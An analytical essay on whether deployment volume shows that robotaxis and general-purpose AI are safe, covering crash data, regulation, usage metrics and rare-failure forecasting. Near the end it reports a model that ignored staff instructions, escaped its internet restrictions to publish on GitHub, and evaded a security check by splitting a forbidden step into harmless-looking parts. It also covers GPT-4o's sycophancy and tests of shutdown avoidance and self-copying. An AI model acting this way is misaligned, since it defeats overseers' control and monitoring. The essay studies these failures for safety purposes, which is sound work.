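| The company pays for all the harm | $20m and $5m | $20m and $50m | Only the safe one |
| It pays for 30%, and others bear the rest | $20m and $1.5m | $20m and $15m | Both |
| It would go bankrupt after losing $15m | $20m and $5m | $20m and at most $15m | Both |
| Investors will add $40m if it grows | $60m and $5m | $60m and $50m | Both |
| The dangerous operator thinks it is safe | $20m and $5m | $20m and, it believes, $5m | Both |

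Deployment volume is evidence of safety only under the conditions in the top row of the table, and robotaxi companies often operate under the other conditions. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly paper. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. The city and other road users bore most of the burden.

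Limited liability is a bigger problem with start-ups than with Waymo, because Waymo's parent, Alphabet, has a great deal to lose. Waymo's expansion should therefore be better evidence of safety than the same expansion by a company with little money and few other prospects. Investor pressure can still cancel this advantage if the reward for leading a new market is large enough.

Mistaken confidence is harder to deal with because it could persist even if companies had to pay for every injury. Waymo put its August 2025 software into wide use without knowing that it would make cars drive past stopped school buses. Its continued expansion that autumn may have reflected sincere confidence, but it was no evidence about a fault that nobody at the company had yet found.

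### What a company must show before it grows

Under California's 2026 rules, a company has to test an ordinary-sized car for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one before it can run a commercial driverless service. The California DMV took the 50,000 figure from the test mileage of companies whose applications it had already approved (*Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). The threshold therefore reflects what successful applicants had usually done rather than the distance needed to expose a dangerous car. The department also wrote that it "will not solely rely on this minimum threshold".

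Mileage alone does little to distinguish safe cars from dangerous ones. At Waymo's overall injury crash rate, a car would have a 97% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A car twice as dangerous as Waymo's human benchmark would have a 69% chance. The likelihood ratio is 1.4, so a clean run would raise an observer's confidence that the car is the safer of the two from 50% to about 59%. Two clean runs would raise it to about 67%. These figures overstate the evidence, because a test driver can prevent crashes in one of the two phases and the rules do not require a clean record in either.

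The safety case requirement could be much more selective. A safety case has to cover how the system copes with faults, how well the intended design works, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and the company's operations. The department can bring in outside experts to review it. Covington, a law firm, notes that federal regulators have only invited companies to submit voluntary self-assessments, which the regulators neither approve nor comment on. In California, the person who signs the company's documents also does so under penalty of perjury and could be prosecuted for lying.

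Operators won some concessions before the rules became final. They must describe the evidence behind a safety case but need not submit all of it, because the California DMV accepted that the evidence could be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV also dropped a proposal to make companies submit a revised safety case within ten business days of a material change, though it can still request one. To approve a deployment, the DMV must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of injury or death, and Covington points out that the rules do not define the phrase.

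The permit does not directly restrict how many cars a company can add. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists seven changes that require an amended permit and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 test miles. These changes include new areas, road types and vehicle models, different hours, and a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed, but not a larger fleet. A company could go from 100 cars to 4,000 on the same streets without applying again, even though some of the worst failures, such as mass stoppages, become possible only with a large fleet.

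Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles intended to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, but it will be harder to check without a crash rate for careful drivers. A company must also take legal responsibility for how its cars drive, and it commits an offence if it withholds or falsifies important safety information. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it would stop an unsafe company.

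### Who can stop a company that is already growing

Before 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which discouraged it from acting on lesser problems. It can now cut the number of cars a company runs each day, restrict them by area, road type, weather or hour, or require a person in each car. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these limits immediately, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways in November. The company must then submit data on how it addressed the problem before the department lifts the restriction.

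The department can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their automated driving system. Waymo's November recall covered its entire fleet and still had no permanent repair at the end of the month, so the department could apparently have stopped every Waymo in the state. It chose to stop only their freeway driving. This was a proportionate response to a freeway fault, but it means the rule's effect on dangerous operators depends on officials' willingness to use it.

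Police can now send companies notices of traffic violations, but the notices carry no set penalty, according to the California State Assembly paper. A human driver who gets enough tickets loses the right to drive, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that got hundreds.

The California Public Utilities Commission controls whether robotaxis can charge passengers, and the 2026 rules did not change its requirements. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that in August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego. The freeway ban came about three months later. The two decisions are consistent, since a company can be fit to serve more city streets but not freeways. But Waymo had not fixed its known faults when the commission approved the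 expansion, so the approval was not a sign that it had.

Federal recalls have done little to slow growth. NHTSA does not approve automated driving systems before companies use them, and a recall requires a company to repair a defect but does not limit how many cars it may add. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 while its fleet grew by almost half. Most of the repairs were software updates, which cost far less than replacing parts in thousands of cars. The main exception was the November freeway recall, for which Waymo temporarily stopped offering a whole category of trips.

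California lets a company meet its financial requirements with an insurance policy, a surety bond or proof that it can pay claims itself, which makes insurers a weaker check on safety. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.04*, the testing rule before the 2026 changes, set the amount at $5 million, about 1/3,000 of what Waymo raised in February. A small company without that money needs an insurer or bond issuer to back it, but a rich company can grow without persuading an insurer that its cars are safe, although it would eventually have to pay claims itself.

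### Cruise

In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let both Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Someone who treated regulatory approval and rapid growth as signs of safety would have had the same evidence for both companies.

Within days of the vote, Cruise's cars were causing the blockages that led the company to halve its fleet, and one had collided with a fire engine. The DMV could have suspended Cruise's permit but accepted the voluntary cut. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then started moving again and dragged her 20 feet.

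The department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24 (Automotive Fleet, *DMV Suspends Cruise Deployment in San Francisco*, 2023), less than 11 weeks after the commission's vote. One of the official grounds, according to Auto Dealer Today, was that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly paper, Cruise faced claims that it had paused a video of the crash before the dragging began. It is therefore unclear whether a more honest company with the same cars would have lost its permits so quickly.

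Cruise never recovered its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it. With that much at stake, Cruise's expansion should have been a credible signal that its cars were safe. The signal was misleading, probably because Cruise's managers overestimated the cars or thought falling behind Waymo was the greater danger.

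The case counts against treating a few hundred cars as evidence of safety, but it offers some support for treating much larger fleets that way. Two regulators approved an operator with serious problems, and it became one of the two leading services in San Francisco. It closed long before it approached Waymo's present half a million rides a week. If most unsafe operators follow the same path, the likelihood ratio is near one for a medium-sized fleet and rises with further growth. One company is very little evidence for such a pattern, and even if the pattern holds, unsafe operators may injure people before they close.

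California had moved faster against a much smaller company. The DMV took away Pony.ai's driverless permit after a single test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. By the Assembly's count, Pony.ai and Cruise were the only companies the department had acted against when the new rules arrived. Two cases cannot establish that regulators go easier on large operators, but a service that thousands of people use every day is harder to suspend than a test programme with a few cars. If regulators do go easier on large operators, deployment volume would protect unsafe ones from enforcement.

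### Uber

Uber's self-driving programme grew where regulation was weakest. In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with test drivers aboard but without California's testing permit. The state's DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked its cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and whose governor welcomed the company.

A year later, Uber announced that its cars had driven 2 million miles in autonomous mode and were adding about 84,000 a week. The total was 40 times the distance that California now requires before a company can test without a driver. Uber would have looked like one of the world's most advanced developers if ranked by mileage.

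On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The system's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. The test driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had recently reduced the staff in each car from two to one and had no dedicated safety manager. The board also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor.

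Uber's cars had probably driven about 3 million miles by the time of the fatal crash. Average American drivers would have about a 3% chance of being involved in a fatal crash over that distance, so one death was a strong reason to suspect that Uber's cars were worse, though not proof. Crash counts before the death would have given little warning. The board counted 37 crashes involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, not far above the rate of minor contacts that Waymo reported in California in the spring of 2026.

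The disengagement figures were much more revealing. The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, while Waymo was averaging about 5,600 in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that could hardly explain a gap of several hundred times. Uber's mileage was public, but Arizona did not require the company to publish its intervention rate. The best evidence that its system was immature therefore stayed private until the newspaper obtained internal documents after the crash.

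According to the same report, Uber's staff were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and to start a driverless service by the end of the year. More miles helped them do both. An observer who assumed that Uber would drive so many miles only if it was confident in its system would have mistaken the effect of this pressure for progress.

### Tesla

Tesla has deployed its driver-assistance system far more widely than its robotaxis. Customers have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a person watches. The robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 20 cars, each with a safety monitor, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, planned to have 500 by the end of that year. In June 2026, only about 20 were operating without a monitor, according to 每经网's *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！* (2026). The service area had grown much faster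 than the fleet, and Tesla had just announced that it covered the whole Austin metropolitan area.

The difference between the two volumes fits the theory of costly signals quite well. In a customer's car, the driver must prevent crashes and usually takes the blame for them. In a driverless robotaxi, Tesla bears nearly all of the responsibility. The company deployed its software on a vastly larger scale in customers' cars than in robotaxis. Tesla can still share the blame for crashes in customers' cars, however. In 2025, a Florida jury held it partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system.

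Billions of supervised miles did little to show that Tesla's cars could drive alone, because attentive drivers could have kept even a bad system safe over that distance. The company's small robotaxi fleet was better evidence of what it believed about its software. Tesla could build more cars and badly wanted a large service, but Musk said that expansion had to wait for a new version of the software. An observer in June 2026 could reasonably have concluded that Tesla did not yet trust its system to drive alone, which suggested that the software was immature and the company was being cautious.

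Tesla had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas in early June, compared with Waymo's 577. By November 17, Tesla had 1,507 and Waymo had 1,321, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Tesla had registered 200 Cybercabs in a single afternoon. Kothari reported in December that the Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas and would start in Miami on December 10.

A registration is much weaker evidence than a ride, because a registered car may not be in use. If all 1,507 registered cars drove as much as Waymo's, they would cover about 2 million miles a week, more than twice the distance Tesla seems to have been driving in late October. A company with its own factories can also add cars more cheaply than a rival that buys them, so a large registered fleet may reflect manufacturing capacity more than confidence in the software.

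Tesla may have expanded because it had received the software improvement it was waiting for, or because it had grown less willing to wait while Waymo pulled ahead. Its crash rate looks worse than Waymo's for minor crashes but is too uncertain to judge for injuries, so it does not show which explanation is right. The location of the growth does not show this either. Tesla still cannot offer paid driverless rides in California, so its Texas fleet shows only that it met Texas's requirements.

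### What a small fleet means

Waymo had driven about 10 million driverless miles by the end of 2023, less than it now drives in two weeks. Yet the IIHS researchers found that its crash rate that year was less than half that of human drivers. Anyone judging safety by volume at the time would have seen little evidence that Waymo was safe and no reason to prefer it to Cruise.

Low volume has many causes, and only some of them concern the car. General Motors ended Cruise's service for good by withdrawing its funding. Pony.ai regained a California permit on condition that it use safety drivers, lost it again over problems with those drivers, got it back, and then moved its operations to China. Its absence from California's roads today is not evidence about the quality of its current software. Waymo's driverless freeway mileage fell to zero in November because of the ban and the company's own pause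 elsewhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reported that Waymo had offered freeway trips in only five of its 13 areas.

A small fleet is most informative when the company has the money, cars and legal permission to expand and says it wants to. Tesla met all these conditions in Texas in early 2026, so its hesitation to expand suggested a problem with the software. Zoox's small fleet is harder to interpret. Amazon can fund its growth, but Zoox publishes too little mileage data for outsiders to tell whether caution, engineering or regulation is holding it back.

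Waymo will almost certainly miss its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and the shortfall presents the same difficulty. It may partly reflect restraint, since a company that cared only about growth might have cut fares or opened cities faster. But weak summer demand and the loss of freeway trips would also have reduced ridership, whether or not Waymo's managers had become more careful.

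## Usage figures for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI means systems such as ChatGPT that people can use for almost any task involving text, images or code. Car safety can be measured per mile driven. The weekly user counts that AI makers announce are a poor denominator for a similar measure, and the alternatives are only somewhat better.

### Users, messages and tokens

ChatGPT had passed a billion active users by the end of July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its September developer conference, puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people. 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026) specifies that these are weekly users, and also reports more than 35 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. In early December, OpenAI was still citing more than 1.2 billion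 weekly ChatGPT users, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

ChatGPT's user total may count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The study counted signed-in users by login details and everyone else by browser cookies, so a person who used ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without signing in would count as two. It is also unclear when OpenAI's public figures began to include signed-out visitors, so part of the recent growth could come from a change of definition, as with Tesla's "autonomous" miles. An inflated user count would make any rate of harm per user look too low.

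Even an exact count of people would be a poor measure of exposure. Someone who asks for one recipe and someone who works with a chatbot all week each count as one weekly user. Anthropic says people who use its coding tool, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week on it.

Message counts are closer than user counts to what a safety analyst would want. In August 2025, ChatGPT was about to reach 700 million weekly users, who sent more than 3 billion messages a day, Samaa TV reported. That is about 30 messages per user per week. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users would now send about 5 billion messages a day, but the last official message count is more than a year old.

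Companies also count tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its developer platform, or about 8.6 trillion a day. Token counts measure computing work much better than they measure opportunities for harm, since a wrong drug dose takes only a few tokens and a harmless computer program can take thousands.

The choice of unit matters most when usage is changing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled, to 1.6 million, with the release of a new model, while the tokens Codex processed each week had grown fivefold. If incidents had tripled over the same weeks, incidents per user would have stayed flat or fallen slightly, and incidents per token would have fallen by 40%.

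### What else a rate would need

A crash rate also depends on people roughly agreeing on what a crash is. They can agree on whether two cars touched, whatever the reporting threshold, but no such physical event marks a chatbot's failure. A false statement, a flattering one or a refusal to help could each count as an incident or as trivial, depending on who asked and what they did next.

Experts disagree even about narrow cases. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether the model had responded acceptably to people in serious distress. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

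The law defines only extreme incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to report how many conversations or tasks their systems handled, so officials will receive incident counts without the usage figures needed to calculate rates, as NHTSA does for robotaxis.

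Two EU laws use the number of users to decide which companies have extra duties. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish how many people use them each month in the EU. Under the AI Act, the number of registered users can help determine whether a model faces the strictest rules. Neither law requires companies to report incidents per user or per conversation.

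A human benchmark is harder to define for general-purpose AI than for self-driving cars. A robotaxi replaces a human driver on the same street, but a chatbot that gives medical advice might replace a doctor, a friend, a search engine or no advice at all. Whether it looks better or worse depends on which of these it is compared with. The comparison with friends also lacks data, because nobody records how often they give bad medical advice.

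Robotaxis also have a bounded task, so similar cases can be compared, whereas general-purpose AI does many kinds of work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 998,481 actions that Anthropic's models took for outside developers. Nearly half concerned software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. The rest included retrieving patients' medical records, trading cryptocurrency and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory, though some of these may have been simulations. An overall incident rate would mostly reflect programming, and it could stay low while the system did badly in medicine, much as Waymo's crash rate on city streets did not predict its trouble with closed freeway lanes.

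The product also keeps changing. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI can also change the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, within hours. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, so two people using the same release on the same day may get different behaviour. Waymo's critics worry about pooling miles from several releases, but each Waymo release drives every passenger in the same way.

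Someone usually notices a vehicle crash, but a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may not discover the harm for months, or may never connect it with the chatbot. Users even give some harmful answers good reviews, because people tend to like being told that they are right.

### A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10 million conversations on average. A company that tests it on 10,000 conversations has a 99.9% chance of never seeing the behaviour. After release, at a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times a day.

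A billion conversations a day is a plausible volume for ChatGPT, since 5 billion daily messages at five per conversation would give that total. If a test of 10,000 conversations found no cases of a behaviour, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that it occurred in fewer than 3 in 10,000 conversations. At a billion conversations a day, that limit would still allow up to 300,000 cases daily.

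The company would need to test about 30 million conversations before release to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. The public would have that many in 43 minutes, so a huge user base is a very powerful test in this sense. The first case would probably occur within the hour.

The company also has to recognise a dangerous conversation when one occurs. Suppose about 100 of a billion daily conversations are dangerous, and an automated monitor catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every thousand. Each day it would flag 99 real cases and about a million false ones, so reviewers would have to read roughly 10,000 flagged conversations to find one dangerous one. OpenAI describes the same difficulty in its work on distressed users, where it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of very rare conversations.

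Even a monitor that good has to be set up to detect the right behaviour. If nobody has thought of that behaviour, 100 cases a day could go unnoticed for months among a billion ordinary conversations, and the growing number of apparently trouble-free conversations would look like evidence of safety.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

Companies can also estimate how often rare behaviours occur without waiting for them. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question might get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of the unwanted answer the question's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by asking the question many times or, for one specific answer, calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word. A test can therefore show which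 questions are most likely to get a dangerous answer, even if every answer in the test was harmless.

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, use the questions that came closest to predict the worst question in a much larger set. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

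log(share of questions scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer questions reach higher scores. To forecast for n questions, they extend the line to the point where the share is 1/n. That is roughly the score to expect from the most dangerous of n questions.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that these scores follow the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight.

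Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The line implies that it will fall by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions.

| Number of questions | Chance that the worst one gets a harmful answer | Basis |
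|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A company that asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. The forecast would still show that a million users might include someone whose question gets a bad response about one time in 15.

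Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had another model write 100,000 requests, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast how risky the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 requests to 90,000.

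The extreme-value method's estimates were off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of focusing on the highest, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates here because they would encourage a company to release an unsafe model.

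The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one request gets a harmful answer when people ask each of them once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With enough requests, at least one harmful answer can become almost certain, even when each request is unlikely to produce one. If each of 500,000 requests has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one is over 99%. Forecasts of this total risk based on 1,000 test requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

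Another experiment tested ordinary use. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts that set a model up as, for instance, a medical or sales assistant, then gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts would be most useful when no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler method, so the advantage was modest. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it would do in a real task.

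The experiments covered increases of up to about a thousandfold. A developer going from a 10,000-conversation test to a billion conversations in one day would need to forecast across a hundred-thousandfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further than they tested, but checking would mean generating millions or billions of questions. They also assume that the questions people ask after release resemble those in the test, but attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and ordinary users find new purposes for a more capable model. Fitting the line to only ten questions also makes each forecast sensitive to which questions the test included.

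*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) focuses on estimating each question's risk efficiently, then uses those estimates to predict the chance that at least one of n new questions will have a risk above a danger threshold. If F is the share of questions at or below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one question in 10,000 is above the threshold, a set of 10,000 questions has a 63% chance of containing at least one.

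The researchers checked this on 309 questions with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the 7,725 versions to predict the other 70%, a set only a little more than twice as large. If F comes from a simple count of test questions, the formula also fails when none of them exceeds the threshold, because F is then 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of users. In that case, a company would still need something like the method of Jones and colleagues to estimate the tail.

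Both methods require someone to name the behaviour in advance and decide how to recognise it, so neither can forecast a fault that nobody thought to test for.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

OpenAI's main safety argument for releasing AI widely is that companies find faults in their systems by putting them into use. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump. The company therefore treated early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and at first withheld GPT-2 over fears of misuse. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this "iterative deployment" and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

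OpenAI also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt. If people get slightly better systems every few months, schools, employers and governments can respond to each in turn. This benefit depends on many people using the system, whereas testers can discover faults in a small trial.

Waymo's defenders similarly argue that operating a large fleet reveals problems. But Waymo's next release will do much the same job as its last, while AI companies build new models to do things the old ones could not. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

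The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks the concession should go much further. The post argues that a new model may differ enough from the last that old precautions stop working or no longer match the threats. If capabilities are growing exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm before acting will "inevitably respond too late". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, disputes the company's account of its history. He thinks GPT-2 did warrant caution at the time and that its release was fully consistent with iterative deployment.

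Much of this dispute concerns how much more capable each new model is than the last. Experience with one model is better evidence about the next if the next is only slightly more capable and the company can withdraw it quickly. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose files people have downloaded. A figure for weekly users does not show how much capability increased with the latest model or whether the company could withdraw it.

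### The flattery update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

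OpenAI therefore took about three days to detect the problem and about five to remove it fully. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the exposure as 500 million people a week. OpenAI's accounts don't count the sycophantic conversations or the people harmed, so the exposure figure can't be used to calculate a rate of either.

Three days is fast compared with Waymo's school-bus fault, which went uncorrected across the fleet for weeks. The number of users probably helped, since many complained publicly. But the model's fault was common enough that finding it did not require hundreds of millions of people. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

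OpenAI launched the new version anyway, because its automated tests looked good and users had liked it in a small A/B test, which compared their reactions with those of users who didn't get it. A larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely, because users tend to enjoy this kind of fault. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had also been a new signal in the training, so user feedback helped hide a problem that the same kind of feedback had probably helped cause.

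OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check. Waymo's school-bus fault had a similar origin.

OpenAI's published rules for the model prohibited sycophancy, but the company had no test for it before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he found it concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those it intended. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. It also admitted that it had not foreseen how many people would use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

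### Users who show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people a week, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
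|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The categories overlap, so the numbers of people cannot be added together. The two measures of suicide risk also use different definitions, since the share of messages includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide as well as explicit planning. Because these cases are rare, small error rates can change the estimates substantially. A system that wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 would add 400,000 people a week, equal to a third of the estimate for suicidal planning.

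These figures estimate exposure, the number of situations in which a bad response could do serious harm, much as one might count how often a car meets a pedestrian. An incident would be a harmful response in one of those situations. OpenAI estimated that its latest model gave 65% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide, but it did not give the rate before or after, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%.

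OpenAI gave absolute rates for a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. The new model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of them and the previous one in 77%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The new model's 9% failure rate therefore cannot be applied to 1.2 million people to estimate that there are over 100,000 bad experiences a week.

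The figures also cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people more or less likely to harm themselves. Some users would have been in distress without it, and OpenAI points out that a growing user base will include more of them. A fair comparison would require data on what happened to similar people who talked to someone else or to nobody.

The time to detection cannot be measured exactly because the exposure had no clear starting date. OpenAI published the estimates nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT. With so many users, such conversations were bound to occur every day, but OpenAI could estimate their frequency only after clinicians had helped define them and its staff had built a system to find them.

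### What agents do, and how closely people watch them

Agents are AI systems that use tools to act, for example by running code or sending messages. A company could measure their use in tasks, working time or individual actions, called tool calls. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic counted tool calls for its outside customers because it could not reliably link separate requests into complete tasks.

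Of the nearly one million calls in the sample, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000 per million, seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model Claude made these classifications, and the company's privacy rules prevented staff from checking them against the underlying conversations. Customers might also have people review the work later, which Anthropic would not see.

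Counting tool calls gives long tasks more weight than short ones, because long tasks involve more calls. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. The median time Claude Code worked between a human instruction and its next stop was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. An average over all users would have missed most of these changes. Newcomers with simpler tasks may explain the fall, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February.

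People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had switched from approving every action to watching and stepping in. As with disengagements, the number of interruptions alone does not show whether the system is doing worse or people are supervising it well.

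Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler, even though complex tasks probably needed more supervision. A rise in the number of agent tasks could therefore mean more unsupervised work, more routine work or both.

### Agents that acted on outside systems

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a case that shows a further problem with counting single actions. It involved a model that could work alone for very long periods and that OpenAI had so far given only to some of its own staff. During one test, the staff told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the test's public instructions told participants to publish on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The model followed the public instructions. It spent about an hour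 finding a weakness in the restrictions that kept it off the internet, then published its work on GitHub.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it. At least six later record-setting entries cite it, and another company's AI model used the result in its own entry. The consequences were harmless, and arguably useful, but OpenAI could not undo them. In another case, the model got around a security check by splitting a forbidden step into parts that each looked acceptable, so a count of prohibited actions could have been zero.

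OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted behaviour, and the company judged the behaviour they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence for gradual release, since limited use exposed behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. But it is poor evidence for the value of volume, because a small number of closely monitored users found the fault before the model's public release. The flattery update, by contrast, reached all of ChatGPT within two days. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the same restrictions, so even a long record of their use would not have predicted what a more persistent model would do.

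Anthropic also disclosed cases in 2026 in which its models acted on real outside systems. As with robotaxi crash reports, calculating a rate from such disclosures requires the number of comparable tasks. OpenAI's July account of its incidents gives neither that number nor the time between each action and its discovery.

The same gap makes a favorable result hard to interpret. By July 20, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. If the model had completed 3,000 long tasks by then, the rule of three would put the rate of serious circumvention below about one in 1,000 tasks, but if it had completed only 100, the rate could be as high as three in 100.
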